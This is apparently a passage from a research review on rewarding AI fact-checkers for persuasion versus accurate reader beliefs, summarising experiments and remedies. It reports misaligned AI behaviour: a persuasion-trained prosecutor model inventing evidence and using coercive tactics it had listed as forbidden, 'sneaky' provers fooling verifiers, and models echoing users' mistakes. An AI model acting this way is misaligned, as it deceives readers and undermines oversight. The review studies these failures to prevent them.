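The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make facts up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims. If so, a developer could remove false claims from a persuasive text without losing much of its effect. But a 2.5-point change is a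 weak test, and the second result is only a correlation.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. This is only a correlation. OpenAI changed the training between the two versions in ways it did not disclose, so nobody outside the company can say whether one change caused both effects.

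A 280-character Community Note has no room for 22 claims, so a note writer trained to persuade could not give readers as many facts as these chatbots did. It could still choose the most striking claim over the best supported one. The danger is greater for fact-checking chatbots and systems that write whole articles.

### Convincing a simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade a simulated reader, using records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. A small language model plays the prosecutor, and a larger one plays the juror. The prosecutor receives a numbered list of the evidence, with instructions to seek a conviction and to be honest about what it presents.

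The juror can't see the list. Wei and colleagues told it that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was true. After each of three speeches, the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is

final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format

where the format term is for keeping to the required layout. A neutral juror starts at a probability of 0.5, and a stubborn one at 0.1. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors with four and eight billion parameters on 1,121 trials, using GRPO for 100 steps, and tested them on another 100.

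Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 and the larger one by 0.37. Afterwards both raised it by 0.86, which put the average probability of guilt at 0.96. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about clothes stolen from a sailor, the trained model told the juror about a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list, and the records end decades before such a video could have existed.

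Wei and colleagues checked the speeches for 42 persuasive tactics, 11 of which they classed as misleading or coercive. The 11 include inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, telling the juror what to believe and misstating the burden of proof. Their average number per trial rose by more than 25 per cent. The model also invented more facts in tasks it had not trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

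The prosecutor behaved differently after training on belief shift, and the same change appeared in models of different sizes, so the reward was probably the cause. It is less certain which tactics moved the juror. In 8,800 trials, Wei and colleagues found that inventing and distorting evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and its instructions. Logical argument was also associated with a high final belief. Honest tactics could therefore earn a reward too, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones.

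The simulated juror may be easier to fool than a person. It was told to treat all the evidence as true, and false claims were associated with higher belief, whereas they did not detectably increase persuasion in the experiments with people. Readers of a real fact-check can open a link, and other raters can object. The fourfold rise therefore reflects a trusting reader, and it might have been much smaller with a sceptical one who had access to the sources. This is also a reason to build simulated readers that can question and check the evidence.

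Some of the invented claims were mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues took invented claims from the speeches and asked the prosecutor model whether each was a true fact about the case. Versions from later in training mistook more of the same claims for real evidence, and they made more of these mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked separately. Training for persuasion apparently made the model worse at telling evidence from invention, at least while it was arguing.

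### Four remedies

The first two remedies were instructions and training examples. Listing permitted and forbidden tactics in the instructions reduced misleading and coercive tactics by 6.2 per cent for the smaller model and 13.8 per cent for the larger, measured before reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues then also fine-tuned the models on 614 trials in which the prosecutor had used no forbidden tactic. With examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, the reductions were 45.1 per cent for the smaller model and 16.4 per cent for the larger. With examples from the prosecutor's own model, they were 19.2 and 27.2 per cent, respectively.

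Most of this benefit disappeared once the model was trained for belief shift, although the versions that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. In some trials, the model correctly listed in its working notes what the instructions prohibited, then did it anyway in its speech. Training still rewarded the model for breaking these rules.

The third remedy subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each of the 11 tactics that a judge model marked as present in a trial. Suppose an honest prosecutor raises the juror's belief by 0.5, while another raises it by 0.86 by inventing one piece of evidence and distorting another. The dishonest prosecutor would earn more without the penalty, but with it earns 0.86 − 0.6 = 0.26, compared with 0.5 for the honest one, leaving out the format term.

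The table shows how each version changed during training, with the smaller model's figure first. The belief gains in the first row are calculated from figures given earlier. The version in that row trained for 100 steps without the list of tactics, while the others trained for 200 steps with it, so the comparison is rough.

| Training | Misleading or coercive tactics | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
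| Belief shift alone | up by more than 25% for both | +76%, +132% |
| With the penalty | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| With the penalty, after examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The penalty more than halved the use of forbidden tactics but also removed most of the gain in persuasion, about two thirds of it for the smaller model and four fifths for the larger one. Starting from good examples reduced this loss, especially for the larger model, probably because it could already produce some honest arguments that worked. Part of the lost gain came from invented evidence, which a fact-checker shouldn't use to persuade people anyway.

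The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, possibly because a model can invent evidence by mistake but seldom orders a juror to convict by mistake. Another possible reason is that the penalty for inventing evidence is 0.3 whether the model invents one witness or six, so inventions after the first add nothing to it. In fact-checking, penalizing each false statement would make more sense, because each one can mislead someone.

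The fourth remedy was to train the model to recognise inventions. During reinforcement learning, it also had to label statements as true or false in the middle of a trial. Some were real evidence or paraphrases of it, and others were inventions or real evidence with one detail changed. The model became almost perfect at spotting inventions, yet it used nearly as many misleading and coercive tactics as before. (This measure also counts invention once per trial, so it could miss a fall from six inventions to four.)

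Better detection failed to help because the model was rewarded separately for detection and persuasion. One kind of training rewarded it for giving the right label when asked. The other rewarded speeches that raised the juror's belief, even if they were full of inventions. Neither penalised the model for using claims it would have labelled as inventions, so training gave it no reason to check for them before speaking. Similarly, training with the penalty reduced the use of forbidden tactics but did not improve the models' ability to recognise inventions. To make detection useful, a developer would have to act on its results, for example by blocking speeches that the detector flags.

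It is uncertain how well the penalty worked, because the judge that imposed it also measured the results. A prosecutor could have learned to avoid what this judge detects. Computer scientists who reviewed the judge's decisions on 30 trials agreed with 95 per cent of them overall and 91 per cent for the six most common tactics, but they saw the decisions before giving their own view, which tends to raise agreement. The pattern was similar when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the juror, so the remedies don't seem to depend on one juror.

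### When the model picks the verdict itself

In both persuasion experiments, the researchers chose which side the model argued. The prosecutor had to seek a conviction even if the evidence was weak, and could never say there was too little information. A fact-checking model reads the evidence before deciding. If its verdict is right, there is usually real evidence to support it, so it has less to gain from inventing any.

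The results from the two jurors fit this reasoning, because the smaller prosecutor invented evidence more often when honest evidence was less likely to persuade the juror. By the end of training, it did so in 73 per cent of trials before a neutral juror and in nearly all trials before a stubborn one. The courtroom figures therefore probably overstate the danger when fact-checking crude scams, but may be a fairer guide for partisan claims such as the Los Angeles rumour.

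A model that chooses its own verdict may also learn to endorse what people already believe, a danger that neither persuasion experiment could detect. Suppose that most people who see a false rumour already believe it. A note that calls the rumour false convinces 45 per cent of them, and a note that calls it true convinces 65 per cent. A model rewarded only for being believed gets more reward for the wrong verdict, and it doesn't need to invent anything. The warm models also adopted users' mistakes, even though nobody had rewarded them for it.

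The reading task of Wen and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to fact-checking. The model chose an answer and defended it to a person who had the source but little time. Training on approval made the answers no less accurate, but it made the wrong ones harder to catch. If it has the same effect on fact-checks, a developer who tracks only the accuracy of verdicts will not notice the problem. The code behind the result is in dispute, so someone needs to repeat the experiment with sound training and real claims.

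A developer can test with less work for the other danger, that the model learns to agree with readers who are wrong. Before and after training on approval, the model would check each claim twice, once alone and once with a message from a reader who says they believe it. If the message changes more correct verdicts into wrong ones after training than before, the reward has made the model less accurate.

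## Can a model be rewarded for what its readers end up believing?

Yes, and it has worked in small experiments. People who read answers from models trained this way accepted fewer wrong ones, or were better at judging how much to trust an answer. But the reward has to depend on how accurate readers' beliefs are, not on how much those beliefs change, and even a reward for accuracy can favour exaggeration if readers are sceptical.

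### Accurate beliefs instead of changed ones

Let *b* be the probability that a reader gives to a claim after reading a fact-check, and let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The proposed reward is

−(*b* − *y*)²

The reward is 0 for a reader who is certain and right, and −1 for one who is certain and wrong. The squared difference between the reader's probability that a claim is true and its actual truth value (1 or 0) is called the Brier score.

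Take a reader who thinks a false rumour is 60 per cent likely to be true.

| What the model writes | Reader's belief afterwards | Belief shift towards the verdict | Reward for accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0 | −0.36 |
| "False" (right) | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 |
| "True" (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.81 |

A reward for shifting readers' beliefs doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right. Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model on such a reward in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. Under the new reward, a convincing error scores much lower than saying nothing.

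Models can persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. They found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the chatbots as more informative when they argued for the conspiracy, so a reward for approval would have favoured the false side.

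The squared form of the reward matters when the evidence leaves room for doubt. If a claim has a probability *p* of being true, the average loss (the reward without its minus sign) is

*p*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *p*)*b*² = (*b* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the reader, so the loss is smallest when *b* equals *p*. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the standard term "proper" for scores with this property. If a claim is 70 per cent likely to be true, the model's average reward is lower when the reader ends up certain of it than when the reader gives it a probability of 0.7.

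### Paragraphs that tell readers how sure to be

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this reward in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They turned trivia questions with known answers into requests for a paragraph on each topic. Llama 2 7B wrote the paragraph, and a reader used it to assign a probability to each possible answer to the original question. The reward was another proper score, the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. It is −0.22 if that probability is 80 per cent and −1.61 if it is 20 per cent.

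Band and colleagues first taught Llama to express doubt. For each request, they sampled several paragraphs and had a larger model merge them into one, which stated each claim with a confidence that matched how often it appeared in the samples. They fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs and then used reinforcement learning. During training, two small models simulated the reader. One listed the answers that a paragraph offered, and the other gave each answer a probability.

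People then read the finished paragraphs and made their own forecasts. The table compares this model with one rewarded only for including the right answer. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right.

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right answer | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Merged paragraphs only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
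| Merged paragraphs, then reward for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers who were always completely certain and were right 59.6 per cent of the time would produce the error of 0.404. Readers of the new model were right about as often but had a much better idea of when they might be wrong. Most of that improvement came from the merged paragraphs, which involved no reader. The reward for readers' forecasts reduced the error further and restored the lost accuracy.

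The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar material. On biomedical questions, with a simulated reader, the calibration error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the model rewarded for right answers. That is a clear improvement, but readers would still be badly overconfident. The model also often stated its confidence as a percentage, which is hard to misread. Most published fact-checks use vaguer phrases, and Band and colleagues leave open whether people and models interpret those in the same way.

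This reward also scores only one question per paragraph. The Spielberg explanation of the *Interstellar* claim would leave readers with an accurate belief about the claim and a false one about the film. To catch this, a developer would have to ask readers about the explanation's other statements.

### Sounding sure only when right

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models on a simpler outcome, whether a listener accepts an answer. Mistral-7B answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second copy of the model, acting as the listener, decided whether to accept each response. Software first removed the answer itself from the response, so the listener could judge only how confident the rest sounded.

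They ranked the outcomes and trained the speaker on pairs of better and worse ones. The listener accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one are equally good outcomes. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. With *b* = 1 for acceptance and *b* = 0 for rejection, the squared reward would penalize those two mistakes equally. A fact-checker may prefer the stricter ranking, because a reader who rejects a fact-check can still look elsewhere.

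Five people then judged the original and trained models' answers to 100 questions. After the researchers excluded questions whose answers the judges already knew, 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one remained. The judges accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. With so few judges, the size of the effect is uncertain.

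The trained model hedged more and gave more detail when it was right. It also replied "I don't know" or something similar to 25.3 per cent of 1,000 test questions, up from 0.8 per cent, although no training example contained such a reply. On questions about common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 55 per cent of its answers truthful, up from 27 per cent, while the share rated informative fell from 99 to 90 per cent. Training only for correct answers raised the truthful share to 39 per cent.

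A model trained to be believed can still answer in a way that readers dislike. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the model trained by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues answered correctly with 100 per cent confidence and added "Duh." The researchers acknowledge that users may find this tone off-putting, and they did not train for politeness.

### Why the reward can favour exaggeration

Most readers of a fact-check already have an opinion, a problem that both experiments avoided. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded answers that the judges knew. A reader with no opinion can adopt the probability given in a text, so an honest text also produces the most accurate belief.

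Consider a claim that is true with probability 0.8, and a reader who starts at 0.4 and moves halfway towards whatever the text states.

| Probability the text states | Reader's belief afterwards | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 |

The exaggerated text scores better. Bringing this reader all the way to 0.8 would require stating a probability of 1.2, which is impossible, so the model does best by claiming certainty.

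The exaggeration leaves this reader closer to the truth, but the model's output would express certainty about claims that turn out to be false one time in five. Other readers who trust the text completely will assign the claim a probability of 1.0, and their average loss will be 0.20 instead of 0.16. Sceptical readers who notice the errors may also discount later fact-checks, even honest ones.

The text therefore needs an honesty test of its own, which scores the probability *s* that it states. Researchers already train models on such scores without any reader. An ordinary reward for right answers treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so it can make a model's confidence less reliable even as its accuracy improves, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses this reward instead:

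2*s* − *s*² if the answer is right, and −*s*² if it is wrong

If an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.8 earns an average reward of 0.64, while stating 1.0 earns 0.60. After training on this reward, the model was much less confident in its wrong answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic score for the same purpose and found that the improvement carried over to tasks the model was not trained on.

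Adding an honesty score to the reader's score does not stop the model from exaggerating. It has the same effect as adding a second reader who adopts whatever probability the text states. In the example, the two losses add up to 0.36 if the text states the honest figure of 0.8 and 0.37 if it states 1.0, but only 0.352 if it states 0.88, so the model would still exaggerate a little. A larger weight on honesty would shrink the exaggeration without removing it.

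It seems safer for the model to learn to estimate the probability first, with only the honesty score as its reward, and then write the fact-check with that estimate fixed. The reward for readers' beliefs could then affect only the explanation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) similarly starts from a calibrated estimate of confidence, then looks up hedging phrases that fit the estimate and has a model rewrite the answer with them. Even with the estimate fixed, a fact-check can state 80 per cent and still exaggerate by leaving out the evidence against its verdict, so a developer would also have to check which evidence it includes.

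### Explanations in which readers can find mistakes

An appropriate tone helps readers judge how far to trust a text, but it doesn't help them check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that others could check. A much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct.

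Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns from correct and incorrect solutions. The prover is then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions become examples in the next round of verifier training, so the same tricks stop working and the prover has to find subtler ones.

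In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from before that training. After the prover-verifier game, helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original ones and more often correct.

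But this legibility limited accuracy. The game increased correct answers only half as much as training for correctness alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the model trained with the game and 80 per cent for the one trained only for correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried two other rewards. The first, a gate, counted convincingness only when a solution's correctness matched the prover's role. Training went worse, possibly because the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without finding any mistakes. This danger arises when the verifier is still learning, so it isn't evidence against a gate that uses a fixed check of the sources. The second reward ignored correctness and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier.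 In each round, the prover eventually learned to fool the verifier, until fewer than 20 per cent of the solutions were right. Repeated rounds made the verifier harder to fool, but in a flawed pilot study, people became no better at judging the solutions.

Much of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable. Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a separate "translator" to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. Being convincing raised the translator's reward when the solver was right and lowered it when the solver was wrong.

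| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both, as in the earlier game | 22.3% |

The low score in the last row may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee note that this model could not reason before writing its proof, which could have lowered its score. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people, but observed that they became shorter and more structured.

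A fact-checking model could use the same division, with one stage to reach the verdict and another to explain it. The explanation would then be a justification after the fact. The penalty for making a wrong answer convincing partly protects readers, because it favours explanations that leave a wrong verdict's flaws visible.

### How people respond to wrong explanations

Rewarding a model for the accuracy of its readers' beliefs would be most useful if readers rarely caught errors by themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared a language model's explanations with a search engine as aids to fact-checking. Their 80 participants relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers conclude that such explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the sources, especially when a mistake would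 have serious consequences.

Telling readers how confident the model is may not stop them from relying on it too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factual with help from an AI assistant. On sentences where the model was unsure, people working alone got 69.3 per cent right and the model got 60 per cent. People tended to follow the model too often when they saw its judgement with its confidence, and also when they saw its judgement with its evidence and reasoning. Accurate confidence figures are therefore only part of the solution, since readers also have to act on them.

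Relying on a model is less harmful when the model is better than the reader. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a legal review assistant that did better than unassisted people on every requirement they had to check. Reviewers caught most but not all of its incorrect recommendations, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them. Fact-checks of obvious scams may resemble this case, but those of disputed news, where the model may be no better informed than the reader, look more like the sentences in the earlier experiment.

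### Showing readers both sides

A single explanation gives readers only one case to consider. In a debate, a second model has an incentive to point out what the first got wrong or left out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helps people judge disputed claims.

In that experiment, each participant first said whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then watched two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and could question either one. Others talked to one GPT-4o consultant that argued for an assigned verdict. Every model had reference sources and had to cite them. At the end, participants judged the claim again, rated their confidence and wrote down their reasons.

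The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary fact-checks because the consultant, like the prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment, could not choose its verdict. Debate could beat such a consultant without beating a good fact-check. Earlier results were also mixed. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which debates between people did not help readers with little time, and a 2023 study in which debate did better than a single adviser.

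Few people will read three rounds of argument about a post on X. Debate seems more practical for the volunteers who rate Community Notes, as Li, De and colleagues suggested. It could also help with training, because developers need records of what people believed before and after an exchange to build a realistic simulated reader.

### What simulated readers get wrong

Language models make poor stand-ins for readers unless developers adjust them carefully. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured what readers learn from science news by asking them the same six questions before and after they read an article. The score is the change in the share of correct answers. It measures whether readers understood the article, not whether they believed it or whether its source was right.

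Thirty students provided the human results. A language model that answered the same questions was far too accurate to match them and never chose "I do not know". Telling it to act as a particular kind of student changed little. Soós and colleagues then made it write a short note of what it remembered and answer from that note alone, which reduced its accuracy but did not make it uncertain enough. The largest improvement came from having it give a probability to every option, including "I do not know", and drawing its answer at random from those probabilities.

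The adjusted reader matched the students well on news articles and abstracts, where its rate of "I do not know" answers differed from theirs by about one percentage point. On posts from X, its rate was 22 points too high. It also still had more prior knowledge than the students. Both faults matter for fact-checking, where texts are often as short as a post and the reader's starting belief determines how much there is to correct.

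The simulated reader was still useful for choosing among drafts. In a second study with people, readers learned more from the articles it selected than from those of a strong comparison system. Using the simulated reader as a training reward would be riskier, as it would be with the simulated jury that chose Supernotes.

None of these simulated readers resists an unwelcome fact, and neither does the novice reader that helped train FaithLens. Cheng and You did give their simulated reader an opinion, and 45 people reviewed its decisions in 149 conversations and found that its beliefs mostly moved in reasonable directions. That makes the reader plausible, but it doesn't show that a person with the same opinion would have changed their mind as much.

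The results also depend on the reader's ability. In the prover-verifier game, a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to follow. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size worked. A developer would need to find a similar range for fact-checks, then test with people whether the explanations had become easier to judge.

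### The need for ground truth

Every reward in these experiments requires knowing the right answer during training. Trivia and school mathematics questions have known answers, but claims in the news often do not. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to obtain. They suggest that a model trained to be legible on settled questions might remain legible on unsettled ones, but they did not test this.

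Errors in the labels also affect what readers come to believe. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, a claim that is true with probability 0.95 will be labeled "true" with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The reward is then highest when readers give the claim a probability of 0.86, so the model learns to leave them less sure than they should be. Consistent errors are worse, because if the fact-checkers who supplied the labels share a mistake, the reward trains the model to spread it as convincingly as possible.

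Debate might reduce the need for labels. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models trained only to persuade, without being given correct answers, helped both people and other models judge more accurately. Unlike a model arguing alone, each debater faced an opponent that could expose its errors. However, that line of research mostly used questions about a fictional story, where debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations, whereas a breaking news story has no complete text to quote from.

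## How far may a fact-check be adapted to its readers?

Readers differ in what they know and whom they trust, so an explanation that works for one person may fail with another. A fact-checker may adapt the order, wording, length and choice of evidence, as long as every reader gets the same verdict with the same scope and uncertainty, and can tell where the facts came from. Experiments suggest that adapting the evidence to a reader's arguments can change minds without false claims, but it is hard to make a model stay within these limits.

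### What may change and what must stay

*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line for a model that rewrites finished fact-checks. In the misquoted windmill claim, for example, the full quotation said that a windmill on a good site could take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it. A version for an engineer might start with how energy payback works, and one for a hurried reader might give only the verdict and the quotation. The rewrites in this table would go too far.

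| What must stay | A rewrite that changes it |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Partly true", to please an opponent of wind farms |
| Scope | "Windmills repay their energy in three years", with no mention of the site |
| Uncertainty | "Will" instead of "could" |
| Attribution | The quotation presented as the fact-checker's own finding |

The choice of evidence is harder to classify. Wen and colleagues allow two explanations of a verdict to cite different evidence, as long as each cites enough to support it. This raises the question of whether a fact-checker may leave out a source because the reader distrusts it.

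The false rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election is a good test. It started with a late update in an Associated Press feed, and both the county records and the Trump administration's own US attorney contradicted it. For a reader who distrusts the Associated Press, a note could cite only the county records, which are enough to refute the claim. It could also add the attorney's statement, which a conservative reader might find reassuring. But it should not rest on that statement alone, because that would replace evidence with an authority the reader likes.

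The note also could not give "a delayed feed" as the cause without saying whose feed it was, since the reader could not check it. It could not omit a distrusted source that was the only support for the verdict, or one that reported something against the verdict. Even an acceptable omission has a drawback, because people who see only sources they already trust never learn that the others were right. Linking to the same full list of sources in every version would reduce this problem.

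### Learning what different readers prefer

Wen and colleagues had a language model write four explanations of each claim: a short direct one, one organised around the evidence, one organised around the reasoning, and one in plain language. A second model checked each draft against the evidence and rejected any that altered the verdict, stated unsupported facts, misattributed a source or overstated the evidence. It also identified what needed fixing. If any of the four still failed after two rounds of revision, the researchers dropped the claim.

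Next, a simulated reader chose among the four drafts on behalf of ten invented people, each with an age, gender, education, news habits, interests and a tendency to rely on intuition or deliberation. It saw the drafts in four different orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same draft at least three times. This rule was needed because, in a small trial, a single choice stayed the same only 59 per cent of the time when the order changed. Choices that met the rule stayed the same 71 per cent of the time, which is still very noisy.

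A model learns nothing about individual readers from an explanation that everyone prefers because it is better written. Wen and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of people who made opposite choices between two explanations of the same claim, and trained a small model to favour each explanation for the person who had chosen it. The model then wrote new versions. Those that passed the audit went back to the simulated reader, and the researchers used its choices among them to train the model a second time.

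Three language models played the readers in a test on 271 new claims, with ten readers per claim. They preferred the adapted explanation to the original in 85 to 95 per cent of cases. Much of that preference probably came from better writing in general. When the same models compared the version written for a reader with one written for another reader chosen at random, they chose the reader's own version in 41 to 56 per cent of cases and the other in 13 to 21 per cent. The remaining cases were ties or depended on the order in which the versions were shown.

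No people took part, so the experiment measured predicted approval, not whether anyone understood or believed the explanations. The profiles did not include political leaning or trust in sources, and the simulated reader was told not to assume any prior opinion of the claim. Like the earlier tests, this one did not include readers who already held strong views, such as the lifelong opponent of wind farms.

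About 96 per cent of the adapted explanations passed a final check by three models, and about 115 of the 2,710 failed. The audit had screened the training examples but not the finished texts. The second round of training appears to have made the explanations somewhat less accurate. It raised the share preferred to the original from 83 to 90 per cent, but the share that passed one model's audit fell from 95.4 to 93.3 per cent. In a variant that learned from only the favourite version of each explanation, the pass rate was 88.3 per cent. These failures occurred even though every example the models learned to prefer had passed the audit, so each text still needs to be checked before publication.

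Omissions are harder to judge than false statements. One test claim said that the Earth has more than enough plant life to absorb carbon dioxide. Two readers who liked to deliberate got a caveat that the evidence did not say how much plants and oceans could absorb in total. A reader who relied on intuition got only one sentence after the verdict, and it left out the caveat. A reasonable test is whether the missing caveat would change how sure a person should be of the verdict. Here it probably would not, since the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air shows that plants are not keeping pace. A caveat that would change how sure a person should be would have to appear in every version, however short.

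### Dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs

A conversation can be adapted much further than a rewritten note, because the model can respond to the reader's own reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, over about eight minutes, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it, such as cats and dogs.

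In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the model than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more, a reduction of about 20 per cent. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who argued with the model ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims the model made in a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

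These are the original figures, and the study has since needed correction. *Science* issued an expression of concern because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and the public data contained stray rows (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The corrected version of the dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), appeared in September 2026. It reduces the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the 20 per cent reduction and its persistence still hold. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

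The follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), tested which part of the conversation produced the effect by varying it in eight ways among 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the model was brief, when it told people it wanted to change their minds, and when it gave information without trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the model had to persuade without any counterevidence. This is strong evidence that the conversations need factual content, and that friendliness or rhetoric alone is not enough.

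Matching the evidence to a reader's claim also seems to matter more than matching the argument to the reader's values. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had occurred in the 2020 election. One version of a chatbot tailored information to each person's specific claim, and another also fitted its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and they did not differ significantly from each other. If that holds elsewhere, a fact-checker gains little by guessing a reader's values, and doing so is the kind of adaptation most likely to look manipulative.

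A model has plenty of evidence to draw on when a conspiracy theory has circulated for decades. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the harder case of new theories in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People who talked to a chatbot ended up with weaker conspiracy beliefs than people who read a fixed fact sheet or discussed something else. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes this approach as countering theories before they become entrenched. A five-turn conversation also holds attention longer than a fact sheet, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of tailoring.

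### True evidence and false evidence

These experiments show that a model can be both accurate and persuasive, but not that its accuracy made it persuasive. The 2024 study included no condition in which the model argued for a falsehood, and only 1.2 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, too few to tell whether the model would have talked them out of a true belief.

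Costello and colleagues filled that gap in their 2026 experiments with people who were unsure about a theory. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. The truth did have some advantages. When the version without safeguards argued against the theory, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing in favour had little effect on them.

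An instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced how much the ordinary model raised belief in the theories, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its arguments against them remained about as effective. Clearly false claims fell from 23 to 6 per cent of what it said in favour of the theories. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model still made people believe them slightly more even though most of its individual claims were accurate. The remaining false claims may account for this, or the model may have chosen true facts that gave a false impression. Checking one statement at a time would miss such a misleading selection, so the choice of evidence needs its own check.

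### Should a fact-checker aim at acceptance at all?

The argument for adapting a fact-check to its readers is that a correction has no effect if nobody believes it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found larger effects among people who trusted AI and institutions more, so a fact-checker who ignores trust will mainly reach the people who were easiest to convince.

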